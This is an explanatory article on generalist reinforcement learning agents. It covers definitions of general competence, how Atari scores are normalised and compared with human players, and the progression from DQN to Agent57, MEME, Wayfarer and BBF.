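# How close generalist reinforcement learning agents come to general competence

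## What is a generalist agent, and what would general competence mean?

An agent, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. A chess program is an agent, and so is the software that steers a robot arm or plays a video game. Most agents famous for beating strong human players are specialists, trained for one task and unable to do anything else. A generalist agent performs many tasks with the same network weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Researchers have built such agents for video games, simulated worlds and robots, and some have presented them as steps towards machines with the general competence of a person. How far that is true depends a good deal on what "general" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

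### Learning from reward, from recordings and from text

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, has all the parts of an RL problem. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and the game's built-in opponent moves the other. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained an agent on Pong in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The agent's observation was the picture on the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked with the previous three. Its actions were the moves the game allows. Its reward was the change in the score, +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. An episode was one game from start to finish. The agent had no access to the rules or to the game's internal memory.

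The rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions is its policy, usually a neural network. A good policy for Pong cannot chase only the next reward, because a well-placed shot pays off many frames later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the discounted return from each time step *t* onwards:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a point won ten steps from now is worth about 0.60 of a point won immediately, and a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.006. A higher $\gamma$ gives distant rewards more weight in the agent's decisions.

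The agent that Mnih and colleagues built learns to estimate, for every possible action, the return from taking that action and then playing as well as possible. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random so that it can discover something better than its current habits. The share of random moves falls from all of them at the start of training to one in ten after the first million frames. The agent stores what happened at each step, draws random samples from this memory, and moves each old estimate closer to the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Its estimates and its policy improve over ten million frames of play.

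Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, needs no reward. Developers record people or other agents playing Pong and train a network to predict, from each recorded picture, the action the player took. This spares the agent a long period of trial and error, which matters a great deal with a real robot. But the agent tends to perform only about as well as the players it copies, and it can fail badly when it reaches a situation that no recording covers. Many systems that their makers call generalist agents learned mostly in this way, including Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network that performs hundreds of tasks.

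Language models combine imitation learning and RL. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing, which is a kind of imitation learning from human authors. They then use RL, in which the model writes an answer or works through a task, a checking program or a judge scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model has probably read about Pong before it first plays the game. When such a model does well in a game, RL accounts for only part of its success, and it can be hard to say how much.

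### Three senses of "general"

Atari games became a standard test in RL because researchers wanted generality. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software that lets agents play hundreds of Atari 2600 games, as a platform for developing "general, domain-independent agents". In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues still described the challenge as building agents with general competency across dozens of games.

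In 2013, Mnih and colleagues showed that one *method* could be general. They used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings on seven games, beat all earlier approaches on six of them and surpassed a human expert on three. But they trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the network that learned Pong had no training on Space Invaders. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) pointed out the same limit in AlphaZero, which beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go but had to repeat the whole learning process for each game.

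A different achievement is to train one *network* that performs many tasks without retraining between them. This makes an agent a generalist in the sense defined above, even if it was trained on all of those tasks.

The most demanding sense is quick learning of *new tasks*. Testers measure how well the agent does, with little or no practice, on held-out tasks, which developers kept out of training. DeepMind worked toward this with XLand, a simulated world in which a program generates millions of games, and tested its agents on games, such as hide and seek, that were not used in training. The held-out games were only partly new, though, because they took place in the same kind of world as the training games and had goals written in the same form.

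Pong shows that success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is nearly as good a guide to the ball's position as the ball itself. RL agents trained on Pong play very well, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that they come to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers make the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent, the agents' scores fall, even though the game is no harder for a person.

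Blüml and colleagues made many such changes to Atari games, most of them simplifications. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a motorway, all the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a changed version. They scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games when they were changed, and the others lost more.

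The comparison somewhat favors the people, who had 15 minutes to adjust to the changed game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. IMPALA's average score across the wider set of changed games also stayed above the human expert's, so an agent's score could drop sharply and the agent could still play well. Even so, the result makes it hard to take a high score on Pong as evidence that an agent has learned the game in a way that would carry over to a slightly different version.

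A single network can have many skills without being generally competent. Suppose a network learns fifty Atari games by recognising each game from its first screen and then running a separate policy for it. It would be a generalist agent across those fifty games, but its training would not help it play a fifty-first. Conversely, an agent might learn unfamiliar games quickly but never play any of them at an expert's level.

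### Performance across all environments

Researchers have tried to say precisely what full generality would be. The best-known attempt is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who started from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula in the language of RL:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

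The agent is $\pi$ and its score is $\Upsilon$ (upsilon). $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. Each environment has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as a sensible learner with little evidence should.

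The formula ranks simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it gets no reward outside chess. A crude learner that only records which actions have brought reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. A learner that also remembers its previous moves scores higher still, and one that plans two steps ahead scores even higher.

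The measure has serious problems when applied to real agents. No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Hutter accept this but say that a definition need not be a practical test, and that a tester could run an agent on a large sample of environments using a computable substitute for $K$. The weighting is also poorly suited to studying human tasks. Even a small Atari game takes thousands of bits to describe, so it counts for almost nothing compared with very short programs, and Legg and Hutter allow that a human might not score especially well.

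Eight years later, Hutter himself helped uncover a deeper problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. This hardly matters for measuring the complexity of a long string, because switching machines changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits. But in the formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a fixed number of bits can reverse the ranking of agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They constructed an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment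 has a very short program, so that it dominates the sum. By a similar construction, an agent that is optimal on one machine can score close to zero on another.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, and a natural one might behave well. But they know of no accepted account of what makes a machine natural, and the one serious attempt they discuss failed. So the formula expresses the idea of breadth clearly, but the score it gives a particular agent depends on a choice of machine that nobody knows how to justify.

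### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to any scale of intelligence that stands apart from human concerns. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, that machines can be sensibly assessed only on the range of human tasks, and that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A person's skill at chess is evidence of general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have learned it with a mind that could have learned much else. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying practically unlimited training data.

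His illustration is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of an enormous number of situations and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would be useless at a new one. He puts OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, in the same category. It beat top professionals, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that reliably defeated it. He thinks testing on more games does not solve the problem as long as developers know the games in advance and can train for them. He says the Arcade Learning Environment has this flaw.

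Chollet's alternative defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\,\right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in the chosen range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it. The sum is over the possible courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability. Priors are the useful information about the task that the system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it gains during training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test requires behaviour well beyond what the system's starting knowledge and the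 simplest solution to its training would supply. Two systems that reach the same skill on the same hard tasks can therefore get very different scores, with the higher score going to the one that needed less prior information and experience.

Chollet measures all these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable. He offers it as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a response written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet also accepts that someone who only wants a machine to do a particular job has good reason to care about skill alone.

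Measuring what a system knew beforehand is harder in practice. Chollet thinks it is generally impractical to account for this knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. That condition is difficult to meet when comparing a person with a model trained on a large share of everything people have written.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, expresses the same idea more briefly in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The word "any" makes this a strict standard, because a single skill that people can learn and the machine cannot would refute a claim to AGI, and no finite set of tests could confirm one. The foundation declined to call the language model GPT-6 Astra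 AGI even after the model learned most levels of a set of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person. Its reason was that those games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the real world lacks.

### A working definition

A less absolute definition is more useful for judging actual agents. From here on, general competence means reaching about human level on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, with about as much experience as a person needs. This definition has four requirements.

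General competence requires breadth, which Legg and Hutter's formula captures and Deep Blue lacks. The agent must also perform well, since one that plays a thousand games slightly better than chance is broad without being competent. Some of the tasks must be new to the agent, and preferably to its developers too, which rules out Chollet's lookup table and raises the question of how different a new task has to be. Finally, the agent must learn from little experience. One that needs 39 days of play to learn what a person picks up in 15 minutes does not meet this requirement, however well it plays at the end.

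Experience here means experience of the task itself. A person learning Pong has already spent years watching balls bounce, and a language model has read about video games, but the agent built by Mnih and colleagues started without any earlier learning. Counting only practice on the task therefore favours agents with a lot of earlier training. A fair reading of any result has to consider both how much the agent practised the task and what it had learned before it began.

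## How are scores on many different tasks combined and compared with humans?

A perfect game of Pong ends with 21 points, while a strong agent can reach a million in Asterix, another Atari game. Pong would have almost no effect on an average of raw scores. Researchers therefore convert each score to a common scale, usually one based on a human player's score, and then summarise the converted scores in a single number. The same agent can look far better or far worse than a person depending on how researchers convert and summarise the scores.

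### The human-normalised score

The usual conversion measures how far an agent has come from random play towards human play:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Here "random" is the score of a program that picks its actions at random, and "human" is the score of a reference player. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the reference player earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points gets 50%. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative percentage.

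This scale became standard after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) to report on DQN (deep Q-network), a later version of their Pong-playing agent that they retrained for each of 49 games. But the scale measures points rather than skill. Where the reference player scored only slightly more than random play, a modest gain in points becomes an enormous percentage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two agents that exceeded 5,000% on the game James Bond.

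### One number for many games

Suppose an agent plays eight games and its human-normalised scores are 3000, 400, 150, 110, 90, 60, 10 and 2 per cent. It beats the reference player in four games, comes fairly close in two, and can hardly play the last two. Five common ways of summarising these scores give quite different impressions of the agent.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | Main weakness |
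|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by eight | 478% | One game contributes 375 of the 478 points |
| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle scores, 110 and 90 | 100% | Stays at 100% even if the three worst scores fall to zero |
| Interquartile mean | Drop the top quarter and the bottom quarter, then average the rest | 102.5% | Ignores the two games the agent can hardly play |
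| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the eighth root | about 82% | Depends heavily on the treatment of scores near zero |
| Optimality gap | Average the shortfalls below 100%, counting higher scores as no shortfall | about 30% | Ignores all differences above human level |

Without the 3000% game, the agent's mean would be 117%. The median is much less sensitive to extreme scores, but it uses so little of the data that it is unreliable in small experiments. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise, because it averages the middle half of the scores and is still not very sensitive to outliers. When researchers train an agent several times on each game, they pool the scores from all the runs before dropping the top and bottom quarters.

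The interquartile mean is a sensible way to decide which of two algorithms is better, but it is less suitable for judging general competence, because the games it excludes may be the ones the agent cannot play. The optimality gap includes those games. In the example it is (10 + 40 + 90 + 98) / 8, or 29.75%. When Agarwal and colleagues compared well-known Atari agents, the ranking by optimality gap differed from the rankings by median and interquartile mean. Newer agents had usually improved on average, but they seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level. The optimality gap is also ambiguous, since a gap of 30% could come from an agent that falls 30% short in every game or from one that is at human level in seven games out of ten and no better than random in the other three.

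With a geometric mean, doubling any one score has the same effect. In the example, raising the worst game's score from 2% to 4% would lift the overall result from 82% to 90%, and so would raising the best game's score from 3000% to 6000%. A single zero would make the whole result zero, so researchers have to set a minimum score. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counts every score below 1% of the median person's as 1%. The models it tested scored near zero on 30–40% of the games, so a minimum of 0.1% could have cut their overall results by half or more.

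A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every possible score, the share of results above it. The example agent scores above half of human level in 75% of the games, above human level in 50% and above twice human level in 25%. Unlike the five single-number summaries, the profile shows that the agent is strong in some games and weak in others.

### Who the human player was

The 100% mark for each Atari game is the average score of one professional games tester, who practised the game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off, and could not pause or save. Mnih and colleagues called an agent's play "human-level" if it scored above 75% on this scale, which DQN did in 29 of the 49 games.

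Later researchers describe this tester's skill differently. Agarwal and colleagues write of an "average human", while Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, write of a "beginner". Two hours is not much practice. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited people online to play one of four Atari games that were new to them. In three of the four games, the newcomers reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the newcomers, because it uses each newcomer's best score so far but the tester's average. Still, it suggests that the 100% mark is not especially high.

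World records are a much harder standard. Toromanoff and colleagues collected them for 58 Atari games and found that, on the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% on that scale, well above the human baseline. When they rescaled scores so that the record in each game was 100%, Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow, had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in only four games. *GDI* (2021) also uses this stricter scale, but caps each game at 200% so that a few enormous scores don't dominate the mean.

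A record is the best performance anyone has registered, sometimes after several hours of continuous play, while the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. An agent could therefore score far below the record and still play better than nearly everyone. Still, the records show that beating the tester was never good evidence of superhuman play. A sample of ordinary people with a known amount of practice is a better reference for general competence, which requires only about human-level performance. Blüml and colleagues used such a sample for their altered Atari games.

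### Sticky actions and time limits

The original Atari console had no source of randomness. A game starts in the same state every time, and the same button presses always produce the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of presses without reacting to the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which stores every sequence it has tried, follows the best one and occasionally makes a random change. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice DQN's 3,501.

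To prevent this, they introduced sticky actions. On each frame there is a fixed probability $\varsigma$ (sigma) that the game ignores the agent's new action $a_t$ and repeats the action it carried out on the previous frame, $A_{t-1}$:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. The delay is usually short, and a new action has only a 1 in 64 chance of still waiting after three frames. But a single repeated action can put the game into a state where the memorised sequence no longer works. With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software library for RL research, found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and Rainbow but leave Rainbow ahead.

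An older precaution starts each episode with a random number of idle steps. It is weaker because the game remains predictable after the start, and methods like the Brute still do well.

The time limit on an episode also affects scores. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Toromanoff and colleagues report that most papers of the time used 30 minutes, although the human tester's episodes lasted at most five. In such a game, an agent that earned points at the same rate as the tester could have scored about 600%.

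These rules can affect a result nearly as much as the choice of algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions available in every game and no signal when the agent lost a life. Its median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. This 1.6-percentage-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules. Most of these figures come from one training run per game, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

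### How much practice the agent gets

The standard training budget for Atari is 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play. Agents normally choose an action on every fourth frame, so this is 50 million steps, and papers that confuse frames with steps misstate the budget by a factor of four. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. This is one five-hundredth of the standard budget and takes about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, close to the tester's two hours of practice.

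An agent's score after 200 million frames mostly shows how well it can eventually play. Its score after 100,000 steps also shows its sample efficiency, or how little experience it needs to reach a given level. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it surpasses people in both eventual performance and sample efficiency. For its unfamiliar games, the ARC Prize Foundation counts the actions an agent needs to complete a task and compares that number with a person's.

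People were far more sample-efficient than an improved version of DQN in all four games that Tsividis and colleagues tested. Within a few minutes, newcomers passed the scores that the agent had reached after 115 hours of play. The researchers call this comparison unfair, because people already have a working visual system and the agent has to learn to see from scratch.

They also tested whether people were relying on knowledge of particular objects. In Frostbite, a game with fish, birds and ice floes, they blurred the animals so that players could not recognise them. These players averaged 417 in their first episode, against 356 for people who saw the normal game, and the difference was not statistically significant. At least in this game, knowing what a fish or a bird is gave people little advantage. Reading the rules in the instruction manual first helped much more, raising the average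 to 1,848.

### Luck in training

Two training runs with the same algorithm and settings can produce agents of very different quality, because the network starts with random weights and the agent explores partly at random. Repeating the training many times would help, but it takes a lot of computing. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and found that most papers used between three and ten runs.

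Researchers tested how much median scores vary when a study uses only a few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs and calculated each set's median, as if it were a separate published study. The medians varied so much that some published figures were far too high or too low, and two of the algorithms had probably been ranked in the wrong order. A reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs. Some papers had also reported an agent's best score during training instead of its score at the end, which was enough on its own to make a weaker algorithm look stronger.

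They recommend reporting an interval with every summary score. For each game, a program draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original experiment. It then calculates the interquartile mean over all games, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This procedure, called a stratified bootstrap, works well with about ten runs, but with three it gives intervals that are too narrow. When the researchers applied these methods to published results on simulated robot control, they found that many of the claimed improvements could have been due to chance.

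Such an interval describes uncertainty about an average, and it shrinks with more runs even if their results differ widely. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) carried out 100 runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs with PPO, a common RL algorithm, failed. Even the standard deviation, which is meant to describe spread, gave a range around the average that did not include the failed runs. They recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would have revealed the failures. Anyone who plans to use a single trained agent needs this information more than a precise average.

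### Training tasks and held-out tasks

Atari researchers normally train an agent on a game, such as Breakout, and then report its score on the same game. In most other areas of machine learning, testing a system on its own training examples would be a mistake.

Researchers can at least keep some games out of the design process. Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings, such as its learning rate, by trying them on five games, then used the same settings for all 49. Machado and colleagues recommend this separation and note that other groups chose their settings on the full set of games, or even separately for each game. The separation tests whether a learning method works on games its developers did not tune it for, but not whether an agent can play games it hasn't trained on, because the agent still trains on every game.

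Held-out levels are a stronger test. Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments, generates levels by program, so an agent can train on some and be tested on others. But the rules stay the same from level to level, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different game can change what the actions do and what the goal is. Good results on new levels are therefore weak evidence that an agent could play a new game.

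An agent's scores on new games may not be comparable with its scores on the games it was trained on. *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) describes a single network that plays 41 Atari games at close to the human tester's level. The paper reports results on new games only after further training on the new game (fine-tuning), and it scales those results to DQN's score instead of the tester's. These results therefore do not show how much worse the network plays on games outside its training set.

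### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have adopted some of this advice much more widely than the rest. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, finds that Atari papers have largely settled on human-normalised scores, with the 2015 tester still used as the human baseline. Using separate games for tuning and testing has become less common. Many papers use only some of the games to save computing time, and Castro shows that the choice of games can reverse the ranking of DQN and Rainbow. The rules also still vary, as two popular software libraries end an episode by default when the agent loses a life and two others do not.

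Statistical reporting has improved more. Tanaka and Mahmood describe the bootstrapped interval around the interquartile mean as one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty. However, some studies still use few training runs. Blüml and colleagues report interquartile means with 95% intervals from only three runs, which is too few for the intervals to be fully reliable.

Comparisons with people are better in some newer tests than in the standard Atari benchmark. Ying and colleagues gave 106 people and seven AI models two minutes of game time in each game they played, and they keep 90% of their games private so that developers cannot train on them. They ran each already trained model three times per game, which measures how much its play varies between attempts but not how much its performance depends on luck in training.

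## How far has one learning method got when it is retrained for each Atari game?

For more than a decade, researchers have usually tested general learning methods on Atari by fixing an algorithm and its settings, training a new network from scratch on each game, and comparing its score with a human tester's. In 2020 an agent beat the tester on all 57 games in the standard set, but it needed an enormous amount of play. Later experiments suggest that agents trained this way often learn a narrower skill than playing the game.

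### How deep Q-learning works

DQN, the 2015 agent from which most of this work descends, learns a value for each action. Its network takes the last four screens, $s$, and outputs one number for every available action $a$. This number, $Q(s,a;\theta)$, is an estimate of the discounted return from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In the standard formulation, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) give in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, perfectly accurate values would meet a condition known as the Bellman equation:

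$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for this step, $s'$ is what the agent sees next, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over anything random in the game. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An untrained network's estimates break this equation almost everywhere, and DQN learns by shrinking the discrepancies. For each step of play, it calculates a target:

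$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and its estimate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\, Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate, and the learning rate $\eta$ keeps each change small.

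Suppose the network's estimate for moving up in Pong is 0.50. The agent moves up, nobody scores, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 0.60. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, the target is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so the update moves the first estimate slightly from 0.50 towards 0.57. Estimates for the moment just before a winning point rise first, because their targets include the reward. The targets for earlier steps then include these higher estimates, and over many updates the value of the point spreads back to the shot that won it.

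The symbol $\theta^-$ marks a frozen copy of the weights, called the target network. If DQN calculated its targets with the weights it was adjusting, every update would also move the targets, and errors could compound. DQN therefore calculates the targets with the copy, which it holds fixed for a while and then replaces with the current weights.

DQN stores its past play in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. Random sampling helps because consecutive screens are nearly identical and add little new information. Mnih and colleagues also pointed out in 2013 that the current weights determine which situations the agent meets next, so an agent that had come to prefer the left side of the screen would get most of its training there. Random samples from a long stretch of play even this out. The agent can learn from old moves that it would no longer make, because the target assumes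 the best next action whatever the agent did next.

DQN tends to overestimate the value of actions because its target uses the maximum of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. Double DQN, a later version, chooses the next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network, so the same error is less likely to affect both the choice and the estimate.

### From DQN to Agent57

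DQN reached its makers' threshold for human-level play in 29 of 49 games, and researchers then improved its parts one at a time. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a version that more often replays steps whose estimates were far from their targets. This version beat ordinary DQN on 41 of the 49 games. Rainbow combined prioritised replay with Double DQN and four other changes.

By 2019 the best agents had average scores many times the tester's, but they still failed completely on a few games. According to *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), an agent called R2D2 beat the tester on 52 of 57 games, and MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, beat the tester on 51. MuZero scored 27,469% of human level in Beam Rider but did about as well as random play in Venture.

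Most of the remaining games were hard for one of two reasons. In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates and receives the whole reward at the end, with a five-second penalty for each gate missed. The agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves lost it time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent struggles to find any reward. The player guides an explorer past ropes, ladders and deadly skulls, and reaching the key in the first room takes about 70 correct decisions. Even if half of all moves were acceptable at each decision, random play would succeed about once in 10²¹ attempts. Until the agent finds a reward, every target in its Q-learning is computed from zero rewards and the network's own estimates.

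One way around this is to use human knowledge. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training episodes from points that human players had reached in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their agent did substantially better than earlier agents, but the human players had already done part of the exploring.

Agent57 explores without such help. It builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which pays itself an extra reward for novelty:

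$$r^{\text{novel}}_t = r^{\text{episode}}_t \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\}$$

The first factor is high when the current screen differs from those the agent has seen in this episode, so it discourages the agent from wandering around the same room. The second, $\alpha_t$, is high for screens that have been rare throughout training, and it falls as the agent becomes familiar with the game. The limits keep the multiplier between 1 and 5.

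The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight $\beta_j$ on novelty and its own discount factor $\gamma_j$. Policy $j$ is trained to maximise the game's reward plus $\beta_j$ times the novelty reward. Some policies mostly explore, while others give novelty no weight and maximise points over a long horizon. The highest discount factor is 0.9999, at which a reward a thousand steps away keeps about 90% of its value. At 0.99, it would keep less than 0.01%.

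Badia and colleagues made two main changes to this design. They used separate networks to estimate the returns from points and from novelty, and added the two estimates together:

$$Q_j(s,a) = Q^{\text{points}}_j(s,a) + \beta_j\, Q^{\text{novelty}}_j(s,a)$$

One test of separate networks used a toy room with a coin that ends the episode when the agent takes it. A policy that maximizes points should go straight to the coin, while one that maximizes novelty should avoid it and visit every other square. When a single network learned both sets of values, heavy weights on novelty spoiled the point-seeking policy. Separate networks largely solved the problem. In Surround, an Atari game in which winning a round also cuts exploration short, the same change raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

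The other change was a controller that picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. About half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it favours policies that have recently earned high game scores or that it has seldom tried. In Skiing it soon settled on a very high discount factor. In several other games it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones with a longer horizon. A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 had let R2D2 beat the tester at Skiing but made it unstable in other games. Letting the controller choose the discount factor made one set of settings work across all 57 games.

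### The amount of play behind the record

Agent57 passed the tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of continuous play per game. The hard exploration games took longer. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, which is some 180,000 times the tester's two hours of practice. The reported results are somewhat generous because Badia and colleagues averaged six runs per game and reported the highest point that average reached during training. Even so, scores on the weakest games had improved a great deal. Agent57 scored 117% of human level at the fifth percentile of games, compared with 0.03% for MuZero, although MuZero had the higher median.

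Later agents needed much less play. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), passed the human baseline with about a two-hundredth of Agent57's experience, though that was still more than two months of play per game. In Asterix, MEME averaged about 862,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had 2,778 after a billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion. In Beam Rider, however, MEME had about 52,000 points after a billion frames, far below the 284,000 that Agent57 eventually reached.

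The hardest games remain hard for an agent that learns from a single copy of the game within the standard 200 million frames. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested their agent Wayfarer on ten such games, with sticky actions and no signal for a lost life. Its median score was 69% of human level and its interquartile mean was 65%. It did better than the comparison agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but none of the agents, including Wayfarer, scored above zero in Pitfall!.

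Wayfarer explores with skills, known as options, that last for many steps. It learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays, and for each feature it trains one skill to increase it and another to decrease it. The main network can choose either a single joystick move or a whole skill. In Private Eye, the player needs to make about 600 moves in the right order to obtain a gun, an important step in the case. After 6% of training, a single skill could do all of this. In a shorter test of 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was about two and a half times that of a version without the skills.

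### Learning from two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark sets a much tighter limit of about two hours of play in each of 26 games. An agent that makes one update every four steps, as DQN does, would get only 25,000 updates from this much play. Training many more times on each stored step allows more updates, but the network can then overfit to the small amount of data.

Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), a 2023 method, combined a much larger network with several ways of preventing this. It periodically resets some of the network's layers and steadily shrinks its weights, which keeps the network from fitting early data too closely. It also trains the network to predict features of future screens, so it can learn even from steps that bring no reward. At its best setting, BBF makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN, and Feigenbaum and colleagues describe its performance as superhuman.

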